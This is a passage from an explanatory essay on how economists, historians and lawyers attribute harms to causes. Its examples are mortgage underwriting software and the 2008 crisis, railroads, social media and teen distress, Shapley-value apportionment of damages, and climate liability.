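Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. They report that credit has only small effects on prices even in a version of their model that separates rented from owner-occupied homes. Because people can rent a home of the size they want, few would demand more housing if credit became easier. Mortgages are also long, and borrowers have to meet the lending rules only when they take out the loan, so a later tightening does not force existing owners to cut back. The disagreement is therefore not only about how landlords behave. Greenwald and Guren's conclusion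 is still the more convincing, at least on whether credit mattered at all, because they took their key parameter from observed responses to credit and their model also came close to a separate estimate of how payment limits affect local prices.

Greenwald and Guren's exact percentages are less certain. In the main version of their model, wealthy savers do not trade houses with borrowers. When they allow such trades, savers sell some of their housing as prices rise, and the share of the boom explained by looser standards and lower rates together falls from 70 to 51 percent.

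The share also depends on what else changes in the simulation. Looser standards alone produce 32 percent of the rise. But when Greenwald and Guren add enough other changes, such as optimism about prices, to reproduce the whole boom, and then remove the looser standards, the rise shrinks by 53 percent. Buyers who expect prices to soar cannot bid much more if a payment limit stops them from borrowing. Credit and optimism reinforce each other, so their separate shares do not sum to 100 percent.

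Beliefs and credit may not even be separate causes. In Kaplan and colleagues' model, lenders who expect house prices to rise see less danger of default and charge risky borrowers less, so some cheap credit counts as an effect of beliefs. Greenwald and Guren count every change in lending standards as credit, even when lenders' optimism caused it. In Jacobson's (2025) model, from *Beliefs, Aggregate Risk, and the U.S. Housing Boom*, credit instead influences beliefs. Looser credit leads people to revise their expectations gradually and become increasingly optimistic. A boom that Kaplan and colleagues would attribute to beliefs could then have begun with a change in lending rules.

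Attributing part of the rise to mortgage software also requires an estimate of how much of the loosening in lending standards the software caused. Greenwald and Guren's 32 percent is the effect of all the loosening, which they represent as a single jump in 1998 in the limits on loan size and payments. Automated underwriting was one possible reason for the loosening, along with government policy and investors' demand for risky mortgages. If the software caused a quarter of it, and the effect on prices was proportional, the software would account for about 8 percent of the rise in the price-to-rent ratio. The simulation cannot show the software's actual share, because that depends on who changed which lending rules, when, and why.

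## Historical methods: tracing the chain and choosing the alternative history

Historians use dated documents and the accounts of people who were there to work out who changed which lending rules, when and why. They also have to decide how events would have gone otherwise, and a sixty-year-old argument about American railroads shows how much can depend on that decision.

### America without railroads

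In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what the United States would have lost in 1890 without railroads. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, put his estimate at 2.7 percent of national income. The loss is small because Fogel assumed that people would have adapted. Farmers would have sent their grain by water and wagon, and people would have abandoned land too far from a river or canal. Fogel also proposed a system of extra canals that engineers could have dug to reduce the loss.

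He called his measure the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines it as the extra amount society would have to pay, without an innovation, to do everything it did with it:

social saving = (old cost − new cost) × quantity after the innovation.

Suppose passengers take 1,000 train trips at $1 each, but took only 500 trips by stagecoach at $2. The social saving is the $1 fall in price times the 1,000 train trips, or $1,000. Economists have usually treated such figures as upper limits on the gain, because people would not have bought as much at the old price. Half of the train trips were not worth $2 to the passengers, so under a standard assumption about demand the true gain is about $690. The overstatement grows with the fall in price. For passenger trains in England and Wales in 1865, Leunig calculates that the social saving would be 4.5 times the gain to travellers.

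Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) used a different method in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. They estimated how much more farmland was worth in counties with cheap access to buyers, then calculated what it would have been worth without railroads. Farmland would have lost 60 percent of its value, and extra canals or better country roads would have recovered little of that loss. But income from farmland was only a small part of the economy, so the annual loss came to 3.2 percent of national income, barely more than Fogel's figure.

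Hornbeck and Rotemberg got a much larger number by dropping the assumption, made in both earlier studies, that markets are perfectly efficient. Suppose a mill spends $80 on materials, wages and capital for every $100 of goods it sells, which is about the average they find for manufacturing in American counties. If a railroad brings more customers and the mill doubles its output, it uses another $80 of resources to make another $100 of goods. The country gains $20 on top of the saving on freight. In a perfectly efficient market, the mill would already have expanded until the last $80 of resources produced only $80 of goods, and the railroad's only benefit would be cheaper freight. Fogel's figure, which had looked too high because of the new business that cheap transport creates, may therefore be too low for the same reason.

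Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railroads, and with the same population, the country would have lost 5.5 percent of its income in this way, on top of Fogel's 2.7 percent. If people had instead been free to stay in Europe, they estimate the loss would have been 26.7 percent. The table gives their estimates for several versions of 1890.

| Alternative history | Lost productivity, percent of national income |
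|---|---|
| No railroads, same population | 5.5 |
| No railroads, population a third smaller | 14 |
| No railroads, population two-thirds smaller | 26.7 |
| No railroads, but Fogel's extra canals | 23.5 |
| Only the railroads that existed in 1860 | 15.6 |
| All the railroads, at double the freight rates | 8.7 |

In the last three rows, the population adjusts until workers are as well off as they really were.

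These figures depend on gaps, like the mill's $20, between what resources are worth and what they cost. Hornbeck and Rotemberg acknowledge that they would find no productivity loss if they assumed there were no such gaps. If they assume that only manufacturing has them, and not farming, the estimate falls from 26.7 to 16.5 percent. Their 99 percent confidence interval is narrow, from about 24.7 to 26.9 percent, because it covers only chance errors in measuring the gaps, not doubts about the assumptions.

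The right baseline row depends on the question, so more data about the real 1890 would not identify it. It makes sense to count the immigrants who would not have come when measuring the growth of the United States, but not, or at least not in full, if the question is about the welfare of the world, because those people would have produced something in Europe.

### What would have taken the technology's place

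People accused of causing harm often say somebody else would have built the same technology. To judge that defence, investigators need to work out what the replacement would have been like and how soon it would have arrived.

Others could easily have made Freddie Mac's main discovery, that the debt-to-income ratio predicts default only weakly. Foote and colleagues note that smaller studies had pointed the same way since the late 1960s. PMI's statistical system might have led lenders to the same result. Countrywide's system would have been a different kind of replacement because, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, the company wanted to process more loans per employee and did not aim to change its lending standards.

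Freddie Mac's influence would have been harder to replace. Many lenders followed its guidelines and Fannie Mae's even for loans they never meant to sell to either company. A rival could program the published manual rules into its own software, but only the two companies' systems could certify that a loan met their new, secret rules. Without Loan Prospector, looser rules would probably still have come, but perhaps not on the same scale until Fannie Mae was ready to back them. Fannie Mae did back them around 1997, but it may have been copying Freddie Mac, so even that date is an unreliable baseline.

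Whether a rival would have replaced a product matters less when the claim is about a whole technology. Suppose 1,000 girls in a city become depressed in a year. If Instagram had never launched, most of its users would have joined a rival, and 990 girls would have become depressed. If no social media had existed, the number would have been 800. Instagram therefore added 10 cases, and social media as a whole added 200. Both figures are correct, but a critic who blames Instagram for all 200 has changed the baseline without saying so.

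### Tests for a claim about one case

The financial crisis of 2008 happened only once, so nobody can compare a group of such crises with mortgage software to a group without it. Historians and political scientists instead use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence each link in the causal chain should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts the tests by what passing or failing them proves. The examples in the table concern a claim that Loan Prospector made a particular lender approve larger loans.

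| Test | Example of a trace | If the trace is there | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The lender advertised generous loans | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | The lender had the software before its loans grew | The claim survives | The claim is eliminated |
| Smoking gun | A memo tells staff to approve higher ratios because the software accepts them | The claim is confirmed | Some doubt |
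| Doubly decisive | A complete log shows that the old rules would have rejected the larger loans | The claim is confirmed and its rivals are eliminated | The claim is eliminated |

Collier warns against taking the categories rigidly, since real evidence seldom eliminates or confirms anything completely. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop them. They prefer to ask how much more probable a piece of evidence E is if explanation A is true than if its rival B is true. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

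P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

The first ratio on the right is the odds before seeing the evidence, and the second is the strength of the evidence. Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing concrete rivals, because "A is false" can mean too many things. In their example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against him if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is his bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it.

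To see what the early indifference of subprime lenders, who charged risky borrowers higher rates, implies about the software's part in 2008, take three possible explanations of the growth in subprime lending:

- Direct: the lenders used the software to approve their risky loans.
- Indirect: the software raised house prices, and rising prices made risky loans look safe.
- Unrelated: subprime lending grew for reasons that had nothing to do with the software.

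Suppose each starts with a probability of one-third. Lenders who depended on the software would probably have been keen on it early, so give their indifference a probability of 0.1 under the direct explanation. Under each of the others, give it 0.7. Multiplying by the starting probabilities and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives

direct: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 7 percent,

and 47 percent for each of the others. The evidence nearly eliminates the direct explanation but does nothing to separate the indirect one from the unrelated one. Anybody who had lumped direct and indirect together as "the software mattered" would have seen its probability fall only from 67 to 53 percent, and might have thought the lenders' indifference hardly relevant.

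The 0.1 is a guess, and there are reasons to raise it. The lenders' indifference dates from the 1990s, while most of the loans that failed in the crisis were made later, after Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had moved into subprime lending. If the figure were 0.3, the direct explanation would end up at 18 percent.

### From underwriting software to bank failures

The full accusation against mortgage software has five links: the software loosened lending, looser lending raised house prices, higher prices encouraged the sale of risky mortgages to investors, those sales led to defaults, and the defaults brought down banks.

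The link from software to looser lending is the best documented. Lenders in the 1994 pilot of Loan Prospector said at the time that it let borrowers take on higher debt payments relative to income. Foote and colleagues quote a 1996 article, *The Promise of Automated Underwriting*, about Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. The payments would take nearly 45 percent of her income. According to the article, many lenders would have turned her down, but the software approved her in three days. This is close to conclusive evidence that the software loosened lending for one loan. The article was promotional, but in 1996 there was no crisis to blame on the software, so no one had that reason to exaggerate how much it had loosened lending.

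The link from lending to prices rests mainly on comparisons between ZIP codes, which support it locally but leave the national effect uncertain.

The next link concerns securitisation, the bundling of loans to sell investors the right to the repayments. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) studied its effect on how carefully lenders checked borrowers. According to figures cited in the paper, subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005, and the securitised share of it rose from under 30 percent to over 80 percent by 2006. This growth followed the spread of the software. That timing fits the accusation, but it would also fit an account in which investors simply wanted higher returns.

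Securitisation itself was not new. An earlier version of *Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman 2014), which disputes the findings of Keys and colleagues, reports that investors bought 65.3 percent of all new mortgage lending in 1993 and 67.6 percent in 2006. If selling loans were enough to cause a crisis, the crisis should have come in the 1990s. But the kinds of loans investors bought had changed, and so had the firms that packaged them. Keys and colleagues say that investment banks and hedge funds took over the packaging of subprime loans entirely after 2000. If so, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had written the underwriting software, had a smaller part in this link of the chain than in the earlier ones. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the two companies were still competing for subprime loans. In their data for 2003 to 2007, 18 percent of the loans small enough for the two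 companies to buy had belonged to one of them at some point and to a private securitiser at another.

Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig argued that securitisation could lead to defaults by changing lenders' incentives, and that models of default fail when those incentives change. Suppose 100 people apply for loans with the same credit score and down payment. Eighty have secure jobs and default 4 percent of the time, while 20 have insecure jobs and default 24 percent of the time. A lender that will keep the loans asks about jobs and turns the 20 away, so a model based on its records predicts a default rate of 4 percent. A lender that will sell the loans doesn't ask about jobs. It lends to all 100, and 8 percent default. The model still predicts 4 percent, because the applicants' credit scores and down payments are the same as before.

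This could happen to any model that learns from past loans, including Freddie Mac's. But in this explanation, the change in incentives caused the extra defaults, and the model is the reason nobody noticed. The explanation also requires securitisation to have made lenders less careful, and Keys and colleagues disagree with Bubb and Kaufman about whether it did.

The last link, from defaults to bank failures, has the least to do with software. Subprime mortgage delinquencies rose by 50 percent between 2005 and 2007 and put many mortgage lenders out of business. A bank's ability to survive losses on the mortgage securities it held depended on how much it had borrowed.

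The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis, could not agree on one chain of causes. In January 2011, six of its ten members blamed failures of regulation and excessive borrowing and risk-taking by financial firms, and concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. Three others objected that countries with different rules, such as Spain and Britain, had also had housing booms. The tenth, Peter Wallison, blamed the American government's policy of promoting home ownership.

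The three dissenters' objection works as a hoop test. American mortgage software fails it as an explanation of housing booms in general, since Spanish lenders were not using Loan Prospector, but the software could still have made the American boom larger. Wallison's explanation may be compatible with the software one, because a 1992 law told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to help people on low incomes buy homes, and looser automated rules were one way to do that. Fairfield and Charman suggest writing out such mixtures as separate explanations, for example "mostly policy", "both about equally" and "mostly technology". This makes people state which mixture they mean, although nobody has a precise way to tell "mostly" from "about equally".

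The whole chain is also less likely to be true than any one of its links. If each of the five has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Someone can therefore find every step of the accusation plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

### The jump at a credit score of 620

Documents can settle what a statistical pattern means, as they did when Keys and colleagues disagreed with Bubb and Kaufman about a pattern in lending by FICO score. FICO scores are the most widely used American credit scores, and most lie between 500 and 800. About as many people score 619 as 620, and the two groups are almost equally likely to repay, but lenders made far more loans to people at 620.

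Keys and colleagues studied more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans whose borrowers had given little proof of income, more than twice as many were sold to investors just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but their two-year default rate was higher by 10 to 25 percent of the average rate, which was about 5 percent.

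Keys and colleagues attribute this to a rule of thumb among investors, who preferred loans with scores of at least 620. A lender who expected to sell a loan had little reason to spend time checking whether the borrower's job was secure. On this reading, the extra defaults just above 620 measure how much less careful securitisation made lenders.

Bubb and Kaufman trace the 620 cutoff to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac instead. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* recounts that in the 1990s the two companies released research linking about half of all defaults to borrowers who scored below 620. Their guidelines then required lenders to examine such borrowers more carefully, and underwriting software spread the rule. A lender who followed it would reject more people at 619 than at 620, so there would be fewer loans just below the cutoff, and those loans would default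 less often. Keys and colleagues found this same pattern, but it would appear even if no lender ever sold a loan.

Both sides agree that the number came from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's advice, but they disagree about who acted on it. If only investors did, the jump in defaults shows the effect of securitisation. If lenders also followed the advice directly, the jump includes the effect of their response, and a larger sample of the same loans cannot separate the two effects.

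The two explanations do predict different things about loans that lenders kept. If investors' preferences caused the jump, lenders should have sold a larger share of their loans at 620 than at 619. Keys and colleagues could not measure that share with their main data, which contained only loans that lenders had sold. If lenders made 100 loans at 619 and sold 80, and made 200 at 620 and sold 160, the number of securitised loans would double but the share sold would be 80 percent at both scores. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders kept. They found jumps in lending and defaults at 620 and 660, but no matching jump in the share sold.

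Keys and colleagues had tried to rule out the possibility that the jump at 620 came from a screening rule unrelated to securitisation. They looked at Georgia and New Jersey, where new laws against predatory lending made some loans harder to sell. The jump shrank while the laws were in force and returned quickly after the states changed them. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws also restricted lending directly, for example by requiring lenders to have reason to believe that borrowers could repay certain loans. They also found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold, so a change in that share could not have caused the change in the jump.

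Keys and colleagues also replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private securitisers would. Bubb and Kaufman's *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* therefore examined the groups separately and found jumps among the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, among loans too large for either company to buy, and among loans from 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had collapsed. The last result is close to a failed hoop test for the investors' rule, since investors' preferences can't explain much once the investors have gone, though lenders might have kept following the rule out of habit for a year or two.

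Together, the guidelines and the missing jump in sales make Bubb and Kaufman's account of 620 the more convincing one. But they show only that the cutoff can't be used to measure how securitisation affected lenders' care, so securitisation may still have done harm. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, still argue that it did for subprime loans with little proof of income, and now base the claim partly on how long lenders took to sell a loan. Bubb and Kaufman list Rajan, Seru and Vig's work among the studies that relied on the disputed reading of 620, so the idea that models fail when incentives change has lost some of its evidence, though it may still be right.

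The result also complicates a simple case against the software. The rule at 620 made lenders more careful with risky borrowers, so loans just below the line defaulted less. The same companies' systems seem to have loosened the standard on debt and income while tightening another.

### The rise in adolescent distress

The same tests apply to social media's part in the decline of adolescent mental health. The most basic hoop test is timing. If the decline had begun well before teenagers moved their social lives onto phones, social media could not have started it. According to the dates Haidt and Rausch give, the decline came soon after the move.

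Passing this test is only weak evidence for the claim, because phones, like broadband, brought much else besides social media. Timing is stronger evidence against some of the rival explanations. For example, the COVID-19 pandemic cannot explain a decline that was visible by 2018.

Comparisons across countries rule out more rival explanations. Haidt and Rausch use data from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories, did not change significantly in six, and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school rose between 2012 and 2018 in 34 of 35 countries. Explanations specific to the United States, such as school shootings or the opioid epidemic, cannot explain the whole pattern.

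But a pattern found almost everywhere fits any cause that was present almost everywhere, and social media was only one of those. A stronger test would compare countries where teenagers took up social media early with countries where they took it up late, and check whether distress rose in the same order. The PISA figures don't provide this comparison. Those for life satisfaction start in 2015, after the change that supposedly caused the decline, so they can't show when the decline began. South Korea, the one exception in 47, is also a problem for any simple version of the claim, because it is one of the most connected countries. There might be a local explanation, but somebody would have to find it and show that it did not apply elsewhere.

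If social media harms girls by inviting them to compare themselves with others, their own accounts of it should also show signs of that harm. Haidt and Rausch cite an internal Meta study in six countries in which one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22 percent said it improved them. In another Meta survey, 37 percent of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 percent of all users. In a poll that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 47 percent of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished TikTok did not exist and 34 percent wished the same of Instagram, but only 15 percent did for YouTube and 17 percent for Netflix.

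The differences between products are the most useful part, because general gloom about screens should have made people resent Netflix too. They are still only moderate evidence about the historical trend. These people were describing the platforms as they were around 2020, and they may also have learned what to blame from the news, where Instagram has had worse coverage than Netflix.

Part of the recorded decline in young people's mental health may reflect changes in how hospitals identify and record problems. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 girls who visit a hospital have had suicidal thoughts. If staff ask half of the girls about such thoughts, they will record about 20 cases. If a new guideline tells them to ask everybody, they will record 40. The recorded rate doubles even though the number of girls with suicidal thoughts hasn't changed. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie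 examined New Jersey hospital records for 2008 to 2019 and concluded that changes in screening and diagnostic coding explain much of the rise in suicide-related visits by young people.

The coding explanation must also pass a hoop test. A change in how American hospitals code diagnoses cannot alter what a 15-year-old in Poland writes on a school questionnaire, so it does not explain the PISA results. It could still explain a large part of the rise in hospital figures, which are often the most alarming ones. Questionnaire results could be misleading for a different reason, because teenagers may have become more willing to admit to unhappiness, and this could have happened in different countries at about the same time.

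False increases in the records do not necessarily help the platforms' defence, because removing them can raise social media's share of the real increase. Suppose that recorded depression rises by 7 percentage points, and other evidence shows that social media is responsible for 2 of them, or 29 percent. If 3 of the 7 points came from better screening, the real rise was only 4 points, and social media's share of it is 50 percent. Social media is still responsible for 2 points, but other causes now explain only 2 points rather than 5. However, if the 2-point estimate came from the same hospital records, it would have to shrink too.

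### Stories that fit any outcome

A sceptic can object that histories like these would fit any outcome, because someone with enough links to choose from can connect any technology to any disaster. If subprime lenders had rushed to buy the software, its critics would have cited that as proof. The lenders ignored it, so the critics now say that it had its effect indirectly, through house prices.

Bayes' rule provides a partial answer, because opposite outcomes cannot both make an explanation more credible. In the example of the subprime lenders, the probability of indifference under the indirect explanation was 0.7, so the probability of enthusiasm was only 0.3. The lenders' indifference made the explanation more credible, and enthusiasm would have made it less credible. If an explanation fits every outcome equally well, each outcome is as probable under it as under its rivals, on average,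 and the evidence never makes it more credible.

The answer works only if people state their explanations precisely and do not quietly adjust them later. Fairfield and Charman require a researcher who thinks of a new explanation halfway through to restart the calculation, with new starting probabilities for every explanation. They also suggest trying several sets of starting probabilities, or publishing only the strength of the evidence so that readers can supply their own, but they concede that the numbers are still partly arbitrary. People who already know what the lenders did will find it easy to believe they would have predicted it.

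In *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman, Bennett repeats a colleague's reply that people who draw causal conclusions from case histories are making these judgements anyway, and the calculation makes them explicit. A reader who thinks 0.1 was too low for the direct explanation can substitute a higher number and see how much the conclusion changes. A narrative is much harder to dispute when its writer never says how surprising each fact would be if the narrative were wrong.

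The calculation also makes it easier to notice when the same evidence has been counted twice, which is easy to miss in a long narrative. Haidt and Rausch offer what they call seven independent lines of evidence that social media is unsafe. Suppose each is twice as likely to turn up if social media is harmful as if it is not. Seven independent lines would turn even odds into odds of 128 to 1. But teenagers and their parents may have read the same newspaper stories, and a tendency of unhappy teenagers to go online could distort several kinds of survey at once. In Fairfield and Charman's method, the researcher therefore estimates how probable each new piece of evidence is given the pieces already counted. If the seven lines amount to only three independent ones, the odds are 8 to 1.

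## Dividing a harm among joint causes and among companies

Suppose investigators agree that the 2008 crisis would not have happened without both loose underwriting and investors eager to fund the loans. They would still have to decide how much of the damage each caused. Often there is no factual answer, because causes that work together do not each produce a separate part of the result.

### Causes without natural shares

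The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained this using what he called sufficient causes, which are sets of conditions that inevitably produce an outcome but would not if any one condition were missing. Each condition in a set is a component cause. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the example of a light, which needs a switch in the right position, a working bulb, sound wiring and a power supply. People call the switch the cause because it is usually the last thing to change, but nobody could work out what percentage of the light comes from the switch.

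Most diseases have several sufficient causes, and the same factor can be part of more than one. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine 1,000 people who smoke and have also worked with asbestos. Of these, 35 get lung cancer: 1 would have got it anyway, 9 because of smoking alone, 4 because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because they had both exposures. Without smoking, there would have been 30 fewer cases (86 percent), and without asbestos, 25 fewer (71 percent). The percentages add up to 157 because the 21 joint cases count towards both.

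These are attributable fractions, and Rothman and Greenland point out that their sum has no upper limit. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work accounted for as much as 40 percent of cancer. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most of the 100 percent. The estimate may have been too high, but not for that reason, because a single case can require both smoking and exposure to a chemical at work. Similarly, even if optimism explains 70 percent of the housing boom, mortgage software could explain more than 30 percent.

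How important a cause appears also depends on what else varies in the data. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which appears only in chickens that have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds some birds white corn, and concludes that the cause is diet. Natural experiments have the same limitation. Researchers who compare lenders with different software, in a country where funding is plentiful everywhere, will see an effect of the software but not of the funding, even if the software could have done little without the funding.

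Data on groups may not even show how many cases were joint. The count of 21 assumes that there was nobody for whom smoking alone and asbestos alone would each have been enough. Pearce and Greenland give an example with two people, in which either exposure alone makes one person ill and both exposures together make both ill. This would happen if each person were vulnerable to a different exposure, but also if one were vulnerable to either exposure and the other fell ill only from the combination.

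### An example with 10, 20 and 100 units of damage

Suppose loose underwriting alone would have done 10 units of damage, easy funding alone 20, and the two together did 100. Removing loose underwriting would have prevented 100 − 20 = 80 units, and removing easy funding would have prevented 100 − 10 = 90. These add up to 170, more than the total damage, because 70 units required both causes and are counted twice.

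The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing such totals in 1953. His method introduces the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one adds to the total. A cause's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all the orders.

| Order | Added by underwriting | Added by funding |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriting, then funding | 10 | 90 |
| Funding, then underwriting | 80 | 20 |
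| Average | 45 | 55 |

With only two causes, this amounts to charging each for the damage it would have done alone and splitting the remaining 70 equally.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, apply the method to people who jointly injure someone. They rely on a proof that no other rule satisfies three conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total damage.
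- Symmetry: causes that add the same amount to every combination get the same share.
- Monotonicity: if the facts change and a cause's additions do not fall, its share does not fall either.

Efficiency is hard to object to if someone has to pay for all the damage. Symmetry, which requires splitting the 70 equally, is more debatable. If lenders knew the loans were bad and investors did not, many people would want the lenders to pay more. Ferey and Dehez allow for this with weights. If underwriting bears three-quarters of the joint damage, its share rises to 10 + 52.5 = 62.5.

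The causal facts set some limits. Ferey and Dehez call a division unobjectionable if everyone pays at least the damage they would have done alone and at most the damage they added to what the others would have done. The share for underwriting could then be anything from 10 to 80, and the share for funding anything from 20 to 90. Every division within those limits corresponds to some choice of weights, so choosing among them is a judgement about fault. Ferey and Dehez argue that this matches the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

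Timing can matter too. Suppose looser rules did 30 units of damage in the 1990s, and careless securitisation later added 70 that could not have happened without those rules. Assigning each party the damage it added when it acted gives the rule-makers 30 and the securitising firms 70. The Shapley value splits the later 70 equally, because that damage needed both parties, so the rule-makers get 65 and the firms 35. That may seem harsh on the rule-makers, particularly if the firms could see the danger more clearly, but again the remedy is to change the weights.

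A more awkward problem is that each cause's share depends on how investigators list the causes. Suppose easy funding was two things, low interest rates and investors' demand for mortgage securities, and neither had any effect without the other. Averaging over the six possible orders of the three causes gives each a third of the damage. Underwriting's share falls from 45 to 33, although nothing about the crisis has changed. A company that wants to pay less therefore has a reason to split the other causes into as many parts as possible.

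Calculating a Shapley value also requires figures for situations that never occurred, such as the 10 units from underwriting alone. A simulation can provide them, but the result is no more reliable than the simulation. In Greenwald and Guren's model, looser credit standards accounted for 32 percent of the housing boom when added alone and 53 percent when removed from the full boom. Averaging these gives looser credit standards a Shapley value of 42.5 percent when all other causes are treated as one.

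### When any one of several causes would have been enough

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This but-for test gives strange results for what philosophers call overdetermined harms, which had more causes than were needed to produce them. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses the standard example. Two campers carelessly leave their fires burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. Neither camper's carelessness was necessary, so under the but-for test neither caused the loss.

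The philosopher John Mackie suggested that we ordinarily call something a cause when it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result, even if other sets could also have produced it. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar idea into a test for courts, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The first camper's fire, dry trees and a strong wind were together enough to destroy the lodge, but the trees and wind alone were not. The first fire is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

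Identifying a cause is harder when one cause takes effect before another can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) uses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though she clearly broke the bottle. The NESS test gives the right answer only if the sufficient set for Billy's throw includes the bottle still standing when his rock arrives.

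Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to make such judgements precise. They describe a situation with equations that show how each event depends on others, and test a suspected cause while holding some other facts fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, those facts must stay as they really were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Holding facts fixed does not make either of the two campfires necessary by itself, so the 2015 definition treats the pair of fires as the cause and each fire as part of it.

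The definition has changed several times, and according to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), dozens of papers have tried to improve on it. The result also depends on which events the equations include. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, consider it a feature of their approach that one thing can cause another in one model but not in a very similar one. In a lawsuit, though, each side would have a reason to choose the model that suits it.

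If a rival would have released looser lending software a year after Freddie Mac did, Freddie Mac is in the position of Suzy, whose rock broke the bottle just before Billy's would have. Freddie Mac still caused the loosening that took place, even if house prices would have ended up about the same without it. Somebody deciding whether to restrict a product needs to know how much difference the product makes, while somebody deciding who should pay may care more about who actually caused the harm.

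None of these definitions says how much each cause contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a degree of responsibility, which is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on this cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote mattered, and each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

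The table applies the but-for test, this measure and the Shapley value to four examples that Ferey and Dehez discuss.

| Example | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires, either of them enough | None | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Three people lean on a car at a cliff edge, and any two can push it over | None | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| A bridge fails under 6 extra units of weight. A adds 6, B and C add 3 each | None | 1/2 each | A 2/3, B and C 1/6 each |
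| Fish die at more than 75 units of poison. A adds 50, B and C add 30 each | A only | A 1, B and C 1/2 each | A 2/3, B and C 1/6 each |

In the last example, A is responsible for everything under the but-for test, although A's poison alone would not have killed any fish. Degrees of responsibility don't generally add up to 1, so a court couldn't use them directly to divide damages. They are also the same for all three people at the bridge, although A's weight was enough by itself. Shapley values add up to the whole harm and give A a larger share at the bridge, but using them means accepting the assumptions behind them.

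Overdetermination can also hide a real cause in the statistics. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) explains that a comparison of exposed and unexposed people misses the cases that another cause would have produced anyway. Suppose a girl stays up until two in the morning on Instagram and TikTok, and either app alone would have kept her awake. Deleting only one of them will not help her sleep. Two well-run experiments, one on each app, could both find no effect, while an experiment that removed both apps would find a large one. Meta's Project Mercury, which asked people to give up only Facebook, could have missed some harm in this way.

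### Heat damage from one company's emissions

Greenhouse gases from thousands of sources mix in the atmosphere, which might seem to make it impossible to say what one company's emissions did. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimate it by simulating the world without them. For each of 111 large producers of oil, gas and coal, they take three steps:

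1. From emissions to global warming. They run a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then run it again without the producer's carbon dioxide and methane. They repeat this with 1,001 versions of the model to allow for uncertainty about the climate. Chevron accounts for about 0.025 °C of the warming of just over 1 °C by 2020.
2. From global warming to local heat. They use 80 runs of more detailed climate models to estimate how much hotter the five hottest days of the year become in each region for every degree of global warming.
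3. From local heat to income. They use a regression on data from 1979 to 2016 to estimate how a region's economic growth changes when those five days are unusually hot. In the tropics, an extra degree lowers growth that year by more than 1 percentage point. Cooler regions lose little or even gain. Growth recovers within two or three years, so they do not count the loss as permanent.

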